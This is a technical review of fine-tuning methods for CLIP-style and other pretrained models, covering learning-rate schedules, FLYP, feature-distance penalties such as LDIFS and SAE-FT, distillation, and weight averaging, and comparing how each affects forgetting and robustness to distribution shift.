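AdamW isn't always safer than SGD. Mai and colleagues found that Adam did more damage than SGD when its learning rate or weight decay was too high. They used a ResNet-50, and Kumar, Shen and colleagues found no advantage for AdamW on ResNets. AdamW also needs more memory than SGD with momentum (16 bytes per weight against 12), which is one reason people still fine-tune with SGD.

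### A different rate for each layer

Layer-wise learning-rate decay gives the last layer the highest rate and multiplies it by a fixed factor at each step down. It extends the idea of two-timescale fine-tuning, in which the head learns much faster than the features, to every layer. If the last of L blocks has rate η and the factor is λ, block l has rate

η_l = η λ^(L−l).

Dong and colleagues got their best result for ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks, with η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.6. Counting down from the last block gives these rates:

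| Part of the model | Multiplier | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block 12 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Block 9 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0.00013 |
| Block 6 | 0.6⁶ = 0.047 | 0.000028 |
| Block 1 | 0.6¹¹ = 0.0036 | 0.0000022 |
| Embedding layer | 0.6¹² = 0.0022 | 0.0000013 |

Block 6 has a learning rate close to the best single rate in the earlier sweep, 0.00002 to 0.00003. The blocks above it have higher rates, and those below it have lower ones. The last block's rate is about 276 times the first block's, and the embedding layer is nearly frozen.

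The decay raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.6% to 85.3% in runs that already used a running average of the weights. A high top rate worked only with a steep decay. Dong and colleagues also froze the lower half of the blocks and reached 85.6%, compared with 85.7% for the full recipe. Training only one block gave 83.9%. The early layers of CLIP therefore needed almost no change for ImageNet, but a task with very different images might require larger changes to them.

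Geometric decay is convenient but may not be exactly the right pattern for the network. Chopra and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient changes as the weights move) in CLIP's ViT-B/32 and found it highest in blocks 4 to 8 and much lower in the early and late blocks. If stability were the only concern, the middle blocks would need the smallest steps. Decay instead gives the earliest layers the smallest steps to preserve their general features, even where larger steps would be stable.

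### Larger pretraining datasets and larger losses

Hwang and Cheung tested many pretrained models under a common recipe, using their benchmark ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark). The benchmark reverses the usual experiment by taking a model already trained on ImageNet, fine-tuning it on one of ImageNet's variants and testing it on the others.

The benchmark uses eight variants. Five are ImageNet-V2, R, A, Sketch and ObjectNet. The other three are synthetic: ImageNet-C has corruptions such as changed brightness or contrast, and ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing convert photographs into those styles. After fine-tuning on variant i, the robustness improvement is the average change in accuracy on the other seven:

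RI_i = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} (A_i^(j) − A_pre^(j)),

where A_pre^(j) is accuracy on variant j before fine-tuning and A_i^(j) is accuracy after it. The procedure repeats for every variant, and the mean of the eight scores is the mRI.

Nearly all the models were last trained on ImageNet before the test, so that they shared its classes and had a working head. A random head therefore can't explain any loss in these models. These are the average accuracies of five ViT-B/16 models over the eight variants before fine-tuning, calculated from the published scores. AugReg is a recipe of image augmentation and regularisation.

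| First pretraining dataset | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with AugReg | 42.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1 |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 57.8 |
| OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs | 60.6 |
| LAION-2B, about two billion image-text pairs | 61.5 |

After fine-tuning, the OpenAI and LAION-2B models lost so much accuracy on the other variants that they fell below models pretrained on less data. For example, when Hwang and Cheung fine-tuned on ImageNet-R, the LAION-2B model lost much more accuracy than the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg, which improved on Sketch. This collapse also occurred after pretraining on 400 million LAION pairs, but not after pretraining on 100 million or in the supervised models they tested.

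Plain fine-tuning helped the weakest model in the table slightly on average, with an mRI of +1.3, though the effect ranged from −4.0 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A to +5.9 after ImageNet-C. The average gain fits poorly with the paper's broader statement that fine-tuning reduces robustness across pretrained models. Some gains may also be inflated because the three synthetic variants derive from ImageNet's own images, so a model can be trained on a picture in one style and tested on it in another.

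The main experiments trained every model for ten epochs using SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64. This makes the comparison uniform, but the settings aren't tailored to each model. SGD also reduced the OOD accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by about 8 points in experiments by Kumar, Shen and colleagues, so the training settings could account for part of the collapse.

SGD alone can't easily explain why only the CLIP models collapsed, since Kumar, Shen and colleagues found large first-layer gradients in supervised vision transformers too. But a learning rate that is only high for one model may do severe damage to another. Hwang and Cheung found that linear probing worked best for the LAION-2B models, which fits the view that changing their features was the problem. They also varied the optimizer and learning rate in an ablation, and maintain that the collapse grows with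 pretraining scale in CLIP models.

The claim is limited to small fine-tuning datasets, such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. On a small dataset, therefore, the strongest pretrained model may not still be the strongest after fine-tuning.

### What smaller steps cost

A lower learning rate can protect old abilities simply because the model learns less. The clearest figures come from language models. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and measured the average change on four general benchmarks.

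| Model and method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 53.5 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, standard rate | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive rate | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 52.8 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, standard rate | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, small rate | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, adaptive rate | 84.3 | −1.2 |

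The small constant rate avoided most of the forgetting, but it kept only 41% of the gain for Qwen and 55% for Llama. The adaptive rate kept all or nearly all of the gain. It follows from a bound on how much the loss on old tasks can rise in one step:

increase in old-task loss ≤ C_1 η √L + C_2 η² L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C_1 and C_2 are constants. The proof first shows that a step changes any prediction by an amount that depends on the rate and the size of the gradient. It then bounds the gradient by the square root of the loss. To keep the main term constant, Prashant and colleagues set the rate in proportion to 1/√L, using a running average of the loss and an upper limit on the rate. When the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate rises fourfold.

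The reasoning is similar to that behind LP-FT, except that the adaptive schedule takes small steps until the errors have fallen instead of fitting the head first. But the bound limits the change in every prediction, including those the model is supposed to improve, so it doesn't prove that forgetting will slow more than learning. The evidence that a model can learn the new task while forgetting less comes from the experiments.

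Vision research has only partial versions of this sweep. Dong and colleagues varied the learning rate widely but judged the results by ImageNet accuracy. Kumar, Shen and colleagues measured out-of-distribution accuracy, but at the rate that gave the best in-distribution accuracy, and their test sets had the same classes as the fine-tuning data. Neither study measured accuracy on the new task, on shifted images and on unrelated classes across the same set of rates. The language result is a reason to run that experiment on CLIP, but its numbers don't apply to CLIP.

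Keeping the weights close to their starting point is not enough to preserve zero-shot accuracy. Chopra and colleagues compared eight ways of fine-tuning ViT-B/32 and measured how far the weights moved, as a fraction of their original size. They report a correlation of −0.82 between this distance and zero-shot accuracy, and drops of more than 15% for methods that moved the weights further than 0.30. But in their own table, plain fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.38 and average zero-shot accuracy on eight other datasets fell only from 59.3% to 57.2%. PMG-AFT, which trains the model to resist tiny deliberate changes to images, moved them by only 0.13 and lost 14 points. The training objective can therefore matter more than how far the weights move.

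### What to tune, and on which data

A fair comparison tunes the learning rate and stopping point separately for each method and each pretrained model. LP-FT tends to work best at lower rates than plain fine-tuning, so a shared rate favours one of them. The range searched should also be wide enough that the best rate isn't at its edge, as Kumar, Shen and colleagues required of their six rates. The head's starting weights should be controlled too, because if one method starts from text vectors and another from random numbers, the experiment compares the heads as well as the methods.

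Studies of accuracy on shifted images usually select settings on held-out ID images, which is also the realistic choice. Selecting on the OOD test set can change the ranking, as it did on FMoW. But ID accuracy doesn't always separate one setting from another. In Dong and colleagues' sweep, learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005 both gave 83.8% on ImageNet, though the features may have changed by very different amounts. Reporting both ID and OOD accuracy at every learning rate would show whether a method improves the trade-off between them or just trains the model less.

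Researchers need separate validation data to measure zero-shot breadth, because images from the new task don't show what happens to other classes, as Zhai and colleagues' longer runs on CIFAR-10 showed. A researcher could, for example, choose the settings using textures and satellite images, then report accuracy on cars and traffic signs. Using the same datasets for both would favor settings that happen to preserve those particular classes.

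## Training objectives and weight averaging that keep the model near its pretrained state

Freezing the extractor preserves everything the pretrained model could recognise, but limits what the model can learn. Mukhoti and colleagues tried three methods that keep CLIP's weights fixed and train a small addition, either prompt words (CoOp) or a small network on top of the features (CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter). On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the best of the three reached 69.8% accuracy and a linear probe reached 65.5%, while full fine-tuning reached 97.3%, which suggests that the extractor has to change for a task like this.

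A lower learning rate makes every change smaller, including the useful ones. More selective methods change the training loss, penalize moving away from the pretrained model, or average the pretrained and fine-tuned weights after training.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Full fine-tuning normally replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with cross-entropy. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept the contrastive loss. Their method, FLYP, turns each label in a batch into a caption such as "a photo of a lemon", computes the same table S of scaled similarities as in pretraining, and updates both encoders to lower

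L = −Σ_i log( exp(S_ii) / Σ_j exp(S_ij) ) − Σ_i log( exp(S_ii) / Σ_j exp(S_ji) ).

The first sum is over the rows of the table (images) and the second is over its columns (captions). After training, the fine-tuned text encoder supplies the classification head, as in zero-shot classification. FLYP uses the same form of training as pretraining, but its loss has no term that keeps the weights or features near their pretrained values.

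The table shows Goyal and colleagues' results for CLIP's ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, R, A, Sketch and ObjectNet. The last two columns show results after they averaged each model's weights with the pretrained weights.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts | ImageNet, weights averaged | Five shifts, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
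| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.9 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| L2-SP | 81.7 | 57.8 | 82.2 | 61.4 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 60.3 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.1 |

(For L2-SP with averaged weights, their main table gives 58.9, but the scores on the five test sets average 61.4.)

FLYP beat plain fine-tuning by 5.3 points on the distribution shifts, but without weight averaging it only equalled LP-FT. It also scored below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R (71.4% compared with 77.7%) and ImageNet-A (48.1% compared with 50.0%).

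The baselines were fairly strong. Plain fine-tuning started from the text-derived head, and Goyal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every method on held-out ID images. For ImageNet, however, they tried only three learning rates, spaced a factor of ten apart, so the best rate for some methods may lie between the ones they tried.

### Why the loss might matter

Goyal and colleagues separately tested the differences between FLYP and plain fine-tuning on iWildCam's wildlife photographs. Compared with FLYP, training both encoders on the same captions with cross-entropy lowered macro F1 by 2 points on ID data and 0.6 on shifted data. This version also did much worse than FLYP on ImageNet. Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder lowered the iWildCam scores by 2.5 points on ID data and 1.3 on shifted data. Adding an equal amount of cross-entropy to FLYP's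 loss lowered the ID score from 53.0 to 50.4, and adding ten times as much lowered it to 48.0, the same as plain fine-tuning.

When captions come from class labels, two lemon photographs in one batch have matching captions, yet the contrastive loss treats each one's caption as wrong for the other. In a two-class task, this may affect half the batch. Goyal and colleagues corrected this apparent flaw on PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of tumour slides, by removing the loss terms for matching captions, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

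A short calculation shows why the collisions do so little harm. Suppose each class has one fixed caption, n_c images in the batch belong to class c, and s_c is the similarity of an image to the caption for c. The image's part of the loss is then

−log( exp(s_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(s_c) ),

where y is its true class. This is cross-entropy over the classes in the batch, with each class weighted by how often it occurs, plus the constant log n_y. With 128 copies of the right caption, the loss can't fall below log 128, or about 4.85, but a constant has no gradient.

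FLYP's loss still differs from cross-entropy in its second sum and its treatment of missing classes. A random batch of 512 ImageNet images contains about 400 of the 1,000 classes. Cross-entropy lowers the scores of the missing classes at every step, whereas FLYP leaves them out. Leaving them out might protect the head, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test this. They attribute FLYP's gains to matching pretraining exactly. Their ablations show that neither the text encoder nor the contrastive loss explains the gains on its own, but not why matching pretraining should help, which they call an open problem.

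FLYP adds no setting to tune, but it requires training a second encoder and benefits from large batches. Halving the batch to 256 images hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it by about 1 point on the shifted sets.

### The contrastive loss with small batches

Yamaguchi and colleagues' paper on the CLIP-Refine method shows that the contrastive loss alone doesn't keep a model near its pretrained state. Training CLIP for one more epoch with that loss, on a small set of captioned images such as COCO Captions, lowered its average zero-shot accuracy by 7 points.

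Yamaguchi and colleagues blame overfitting caused by the restricted batch size. In a small batch, each image is compared with few captions. A photograph of a tulip may only need to match its own caption better than captions about trains and kitchens, so the model can reach a low loss without distinguishing tulips from other flowers. This would explain why accuracy fell from 59.8% to 46.3% on kinds of flower and from 60.1% to 47.6% on models of car, but only from 59.9% to 58.3% on UCF, a dataset of human actions. The change of data could also explain this pattern, because general captions rarely name species or car models.

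Their remedy is partly distillation, training a new model to reproduce the outputs of an old one. For each image, the target is a blend of the correct match and the probabilities the original CLIP assigns to the captions in the batch. In the three-image batch from the first section, the original model gave the lemon photograph probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. An equal blend with the correct answer (1, 0, 0) gives 0.94, 0.06 and 0.0005. With this target, training no longer penalizes all similarity between a yellow lemon and a yellow bus.

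This blend raised the average to 53.1%, slightly above the original 52.7%. Distillation without the correct matches gave 52.9%, so most of the protection came from the old model's outputs. The full method also pulls the image and text vectors of each pair towards a shared random vector z_ref, drawn from a standard Gaussian, by adding

½( ‖z_img − z_ref‖² + ‖z_txt − z_ref‖² ).

CLIP-Refine reached 54.7%. Its random targets bring image and caption vectors into the same distribution without collapsing each pair onto one point. The method runs on a single GPU, but every image and caption must pass through a frozen copy of CLIP as well as the model being trained.

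### Distance in weights and distance in features

A direct way to keep a model near its starting point is to charge it for moving. L2-SP charges for the distance in weights:

L = L_CE + λ‖θ − θ_0‖²,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, θ the current weights of the image encoder, θ_0 their pretrained values, and λ the strength of the penalty. It needs a stored copy of θ_0 but no second pass through a network.

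LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues introduced, charges for the distance in features instead:

L = L_CE + λ · (1/N) Σ_i ‖Φ_θ(x_i) − Φ_θ₀(x_i)‖².

The sum runs over the fine-tuning images. Φ(x) takes the outputs at five points in the network, including the final features, scales each to length one, and joins them into a single vector, which has 192,000 numbers per image for a ViT-B/32.

In the two-dimensional example of the linear theory, both penalties equal λ(b_1 − 0.8)², because only b_1 moves and the only training input is (1, 0). The total loss is zero only at b_1 = 0.8 and v = 1, the correct rule. Starting from v = 0, b_1 first rises because the head is too small, then returns to 0.8 as the head grows. Mukhoti and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned CLIP with L2-SP. The weights and features moved away from their pretrained values early in training and later came part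 of the way back.

A slightly larger extractor shows how the penalties differ. Let the feature be φ(x) = c(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2), with all three pretrained weights equal to 1. The training image is (3, 0.1), and an image from another task is (0.1, 3). The pretrained feature is 3.1 for both images.

| Change to the extractor | Squared distance in weights | Squared change in feature, training image | Squared change in feature, other image |
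|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 rises to 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.0025 |
| a_2 rises to 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 9 |
| c doubles, a_1 and a_2 halve | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

L2-SP penalizes the third change most, even though that change has no effect on any image. LDIFS doesn't penalize the third change at all, but it barely penalizes raising a_2 either, and raising a_2 ruins the feature of the other image. Training is unlikely to raise a_2 much, though, because on the training image the gradient for a_2 is only a thirtieth of the gradient for a_1.

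This may help explain why LDIFS doesn't need images from the tasks it protects. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied it only to satellite images from EuroSAT, the features of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign images also stayed close to their pretrained values.

### Concept forgetting under eight methods

Mukhoti and colleagues tested L2-SP and LDIFS on their benchmark of ten fine-tuning tasks, starting each method from both a text-derived head and a probed head. The first two columns below are averages over all ten tasks. The last two show the average change on the other datasets after fine-tuning on SVHN, the most damaging task. All the averages except those for Δ_LP after SVHN are calculated from the published results.

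| Method | Probe accuracy on the new task | Average Δ_LP | Δ_LP after SVHN | Δ_ZS after SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.9 | −4.4 | −11.1 | −23.4 |
| FLYP | 92.2 | −5.1 | −10.7 | −28.9 |
| FLYP with cross-entropy | 91.7 | −3.9 | −10.4 | −21.9 |
| LP-FT | 91.6 | −2.6 | −8.7 | −25.4 |
| L2-SP, text head | 90.8 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −7.1 |
| L2-SP, probed head | 90.7 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −11.8 |
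| LDIFS, text head | 92.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| LDIFS, probed head | 91.7 | +0.9 | −0.3 | −2.7 |

The L2-SP and LDIFS penalties both prevented most of the forgetting, but L2-SP lowered accuracy on the new task by about a point. Its largest drop was on the DTD texture dataset, where L2-SP starting from the text head reached 73.0% and plain fine-tuning reached 77.2%. LDIFS reduced accuracy little or not at all on average. Starting from a probed head, it also had the highest Δ_LP on eight of the ten tasks.

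The positive averages for LDIFS depend heavily on single datasets, so they don't show that it improves features in general. After fine-tuning on MNIST, its average Δ_LP from a probed head was +2.6, but most of that came from a gain of 16.8 points on SVHN, which also consists of digits. The other seven datasets gained 0.6 points on average. The +1.1 in the last column depends on a gain of 41.9 points on MNIST. Without MNIST, the average is −4.7, which is still far better than the −32.3 for plain fine-tuning.

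A probed head protects the features but can weaken their match with text. LP-FT on Stanford Cars raised probe accuracy on Cars by 4.1 points but lowered zero-shot accuracy on Cars by 5.6 points. LDIFS from a probed head also lowered zero-shot accuracy, by 3.2 points, while LDIFS from the text head raised it by 20.5. This is probably because the features adapt to the head they train with, and the probed head no longer consists of text vectors. The text head is therefore the better choice for users who want to keep classifying images by captions, and with LDIFS its Δ_LP is only about 0.3 points lower than with the probed head.

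LDIFS also worked on the nine pretrained models that Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. When fine-tuning started with a head trained by linear probing, LDIFS raised the average Δ_LP from −2.3 to +0.2 for CLIP's ViT-L/14, and from −5.1 to −0.9 for the smaller of the two masked autoencoders.

The main setting for LDIFS is λ. Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 100 and compared their accuracy on held-out images from the new task. A value of 10 generally did best, so they used it throughout. They didn't use any of the datasets in the forgetting test to choose it, which makes the result more convincing. However, every method had the same learning rate and batch size, so FLYP and LP-FT may not have had suitable settings, and each result comes from a single run.

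### Penalising new directions in the features

LDIFS treats all changes of the same size alike. Morelli and colleagues tried to distinguish between changes in meaning using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a dense vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

CLIP's final features for a photograph of a fire engine form a vector r of 512 numbers, hardly any of which means anything alone. A sparse autoencoder multiplies r by a matrix W_e to get 2,048 activations, then keeps only the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero, which gives a vector s. A second matrix, W_d, turns s back into 512 numbers, and training makes W_d s as close to r as possible. Each of the 2,048 columns of W_d is a direction in feature space. Because only 16 can be active for any image, many come to stand for something recognisable, such as ladders or red paint.

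Their method, SAE-FT, first trains this autoencoder on the pretrained model's features and then freezes it. During fine-tuning, it adds two penalties to cross-entropy. Let Δr and Δs be the changes in an image's features and activations since pretraining. The first penalty is

‖Δr − W_d Δs‖²,

which is zero when the dictionary accounts for the whole change. The second is

(1/p) Σ_k (1 − m_k)|s_k|,

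where p is the size of the dictionary, s_k is the current activation of direction k, and m_k is 1 if that direction was active before fine-tuning and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the autoencoder kept only two directions, and the fire engine started with 0.4 for "ladder" and 0.9 for "red paint". To help separate fire engines from red pickup trucks, fine-tuning could change these values to 0.9 and 0.4 without increasing the second penalty. Replacing "red paint" with a new direction would increase it. Since the number of active directions is fixed, discouraging new ones also keeps the old ones in use.

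The table gives results for ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The distribution shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The other datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL, use classification heads built from text.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts | Mean zero-shot accuracy on four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 86.7 |
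| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 83.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 85.0 |
| WiSE-FT (weight averaging) | 81.7 | 64.4 | 86.5 |
| L2 penalty on final features | 82.8 | 64.5 | 87.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 87.8 |

SAE-FT had the best results, but a plain L2 penalty on the final features, λ‖Δr‖², did almost as well without an autoencoder. The 0.1-point difference on the shifts is no larger than the variation between training runs. The two methods tied on FMoW. The best evidence that the dictionary helps is from iWildCam, where SAE-FT scored 38.1 on shifted data and the L2 penalty scored 34.7. However, SAE-FT's runs varied there by 1.6 points. Morelli and colleagues call the gains over a direct penalty marginal and put more weight on interpretability.

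SAE-FT changed which directions were active for an image less than the other methods did. Of all the directions active for an image before or after fine-tuning, 78% were active both times with SAE-FT, compared with 67% for the L2 penalty, 43% for WiSE-FT and 19% for plain fine-tuning. In one example, zero-shot CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "schooner" direction was still active, but the "pirate ship" direction was stronger.

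The method adds little computation. On one A100 GPU, preparing the features and training the autoencoder took about 70 minutes, compared with about 18 hours for ten epochs of fine-tuning. Choosing the settings is harder. With 32 active directions instead of 16, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 78.5% to 72.0%. Doubling or halving the size of the dictionary lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Morelli and colleagues didn't retune the strength of the penalties for these variants, so the method may be less sensitive to these settings than it appears. They also copied most of the baseline figures from other papers, including those for plain fine-tuning and FLYP.

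The success of the simple L2 penalty conflicts with a finding by Mukhoti and colleagues. When they restricted LDIFS to the final features and fine-tuned on EuroSAT, it protected other tasks much less than the full version did. The training data may explain the difference, because holding the final features fixed on a million varied photographs leaves the earlier layers little freedom to change, while holding them fixed on satellite images constrains those layers only for that kind of image.

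### Distillation on made-up class names

Another option is to hold CLIP's scores fixed, since its features matter to users through the scores they produce. A classic method, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes in the probabilities that a model assigns to its old classes. Ding and colleagues point out that CLIP has no list of old classes. A direct adaptation has to use the new task's classes, which give little information about the rest of what CLIP can recognise.

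Their solution, VR-LwF, makes up classes. It feeds random sequences of vocabulary through the old and the new text encoder, scores each training image against them with both models, and penalises the difference. In general form, such a loss is

L = L_CE − β Σ_c p_old(c) log p_new(c),

where c runs over the replayed classes and β sets the strength. The second term is smallest when the new model's probabilities equal the old ones. (For the direct adaptation, Ding and colleagues print p_old and p_new the other way round. That version is smallest when the new model puts all its probability on the old model's top class, so it is probably a misprint.)

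Using random names can protect the pretrained features more than using real ones, because random names can be more numerous. If the text encoder stays fixed, matching the probabilities for the names of ten digits fixes only nine differences between similarities, so a 512-dimensional feature vector can still move in 503 independent directions. With 513 names whose text vectors are in general position, the feature vector can't change. The names don't have to describe the image, as long as their text vectors point in many different directions.

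Ding and colleagues report that VR-LwF largely prevented forgetting and beat adaptations of four existing continual-learning methods, including Learning without Forgetting. Training requires the old model and a value for β, but no old images.

Adapting Learning without Forgetting directly to CLIP also helped little in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned CLIP on SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then RESISC45, and measured probe accuracy on six other datasets. Accuracy ended 5.1 points below its earlier best with plain fine-tuning, 4.2 below with Learning without Forgetting, and 2.8 below with the best of the five continual-learning methods they tried. With LDIFS starting from a probed head, it ended 0.1 above. They didn't test VR-LwF, so how it compares with these methods is unknown.

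### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT, leaves training as it is and repairs the model afterwards. It combines the pretrained weights θ_0 with the fine-tuned weights θ_1:

θ = (1 − α)θ_0 + αθ_1.

Weight interpolation combines the pretrained and fine-tuned weights using a coefficient α, giving the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco et al., 2022) uses this approach in a method called PAINT. Interpolation doesn't make the final model larger or slower, and the only setting to choose is α.

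In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging raised the fine-tuned model's mean accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts from 54.9% to 61.3%, which was also above the zero-shot model's accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.3% to 82.5%. The effect can be larger with other pretrained models. In Morelli and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning SigLIP2, a more recent image-text model, lowered its mean accuracy on four shifts from 71.8% to 60.5%, and averaging with α = 0.5 raised it to 72.8%.

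One explanation starts from a simplified case in which a network's output is linear in its weights. Averaging two models' weights is then the same as averaging their outputs, which helps when the models make different mistakes and the one that is right is more confident. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a lemon 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model gives 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the combined model correctly answers "lemon".

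Real networks are not linear in this way. Morelli and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to measure how similar the averaged features were to those of the zero-shot model. The similarity was 0.67 when they averaged the features of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and 0.83 when they averaged the weights. Weight averaging therefore stays closer to the pretrained features than output averaging does. They suggest that WiSE-FT works by balancing zero-shot and task-specific features.

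In the two-dimensional example, weight averaging can help or fail depending on where fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning from v = 0 ended at b_1 = 1.087 and v = 0.736, and it predicted 0.44 for the OOD input instead of 0.6. Averaging these weights equally with the pretrained features and the correct head (b_1 = 0.8 and v = 1) raises that prediction to 0.52, while the prediction for the training input changes only from 0.80 to 0.82. But fine-tuning from v = −1 ended at b_1 = −0.8 and v = −1. Averaging those weights with the correct model makes both b_1 and v zero, so the averaged model predicts 0 for every image that contains only the training direction, although both original models fitted it exactly. Averaging is only safe if the two models compute their predictions in compatible ways, which is much more likely when fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot head.

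It also helps little when the zero-shot model is poor. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 on iWildCam (macro F1) and FMoW (accuracy, measured on the worst region for shifted data).

| α | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, shifted | FMoW, ID | FMoW, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| 0.8 | 44.8 | 33.1 | – | – |
| 0.9 | – | – | 69.2 | 42.1 |
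| 1 (fine-tuned) | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |

Morelli and colleagues list 0.8 and 0.9 as the best values of α for the two datasets. The fine-tuned model in the last row comes from another paper, which may be why it beats the average with the best listed α on iWildCam. Goyal and colleagues averaged their own models and found that averaging did not improve plain fine-tuning on iWildCam or any method on FMoW.

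The choice of α is a weak point for other tasks too. Mukhoti and colleagues picked the value with the highest validation accuracy on the new task. For plain fine-tuning, averaging then changed the mean Δ_LP from −1.7 to −0.1 after CIFAR-10 and from −5.6 to −1.2 after EuroSAT, but only from −11.0 to −7.2 after SVHN. Zero-shot CLIP is bad at reading house numbers, so accuracy on SVHN probably favoured a value close to the fine-tuned model, and most of the damage remained. (The exact sizes are uncertain. They describe these as means over five datasets, but their detailed results for CIFAR-10 give −3.0 for those five before averaging.)

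Adding weight averaging to the other methods raised Δ_LP for all eight of them on all three tasks. Combining it with LDIFS, starting from a linear-probed head, gave the best results, including a Δ_LP of +0.3 after fine-tuning on SVHN.

### Different rankings on shifted images and other tasks

Two of the experiments are fairly comparable because both teams fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy on the five shifts, and Mukhoti and colleagues measured Δ_LP on textures, satellite images, aerial scenes, traffic signs and house numbers.

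| Method | Mean accuracy on five shifts | Average Δ_LP on five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.9 | −2.9 |
| L2-SP | 57.8 | −1.0 |
| LP-FT | 60.3 | −1.7 |
| FLYP | 60.2 | −2.9 |

FLYP matched the best method on shifted images but caused as much forgetting as plain fine-tuning. L2-SP caused the least forgetting but scored more than 2 points below FLYP on the shifted images. With the smaller ViT-B/32, FLYP had the worst average Δ_LP of all eight methods on seven of the ten fine-tuning tasks.

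Part of the reason is that the tests measure different things. The ImageNet variants reuse class names on which FLYP has trained both encoders. If the text vector for "lemon" improves, the model may recognise more sketches of lemons, even if its features for road signs get worse. Δ_LP doesn't involve the text encoder, and better accuracy on the fine-tuning task doesn't raise it. A linear probe, by contrast, has a Δ_LP of exactly zero because its extractor is frozen, yet it scored below zero-shot CLIP on the shifts.

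The loss itself also seems to matter. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, a version of FLYP that trains both encoders with cross-entropy forgot less than FLYP in nine of the ten tasks, although Goyal and colleagues had found it worse than FLYP on shifted images. Both versions train the text encoder, so that can't explain FLYP's extra forgetting. In pretraining, the contrastive loss compared each image with captions about almost anything. In a batch of 128 house numbers, the captions name only ten digits, so the same loss formula lacks the variety that made the features broad. Mukhoti and colleagues also used batches a quarter the size of those Goyal and colleagues used for ImageNet and didn't tune FLYP's learning rate, which may have put FLYP at a disadvantage.

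FLYP does less badly on nearby tasks. In Morelli and colleagues' table, it kept more zero-shot accuracy than plain fine-tuning on four datasets of mostly everyday objects, which have much in common with ImageNet. Results on these datasets give little evidence of how FLYP affects accuracy on traffic signs or satellite images.

Penalties on feature change have performed best on both tests, but in separate experiments. The L2 penalty and SAE-FT did well on shifted images and everyday objects after fine-tuning on ImageNet, one of the least damaging tasks. LDIFS prevented nearly all the forgetting after fine-tuning on SVHN and MNIST, but Mukhoti and colleagues didn't test it on shifted images.
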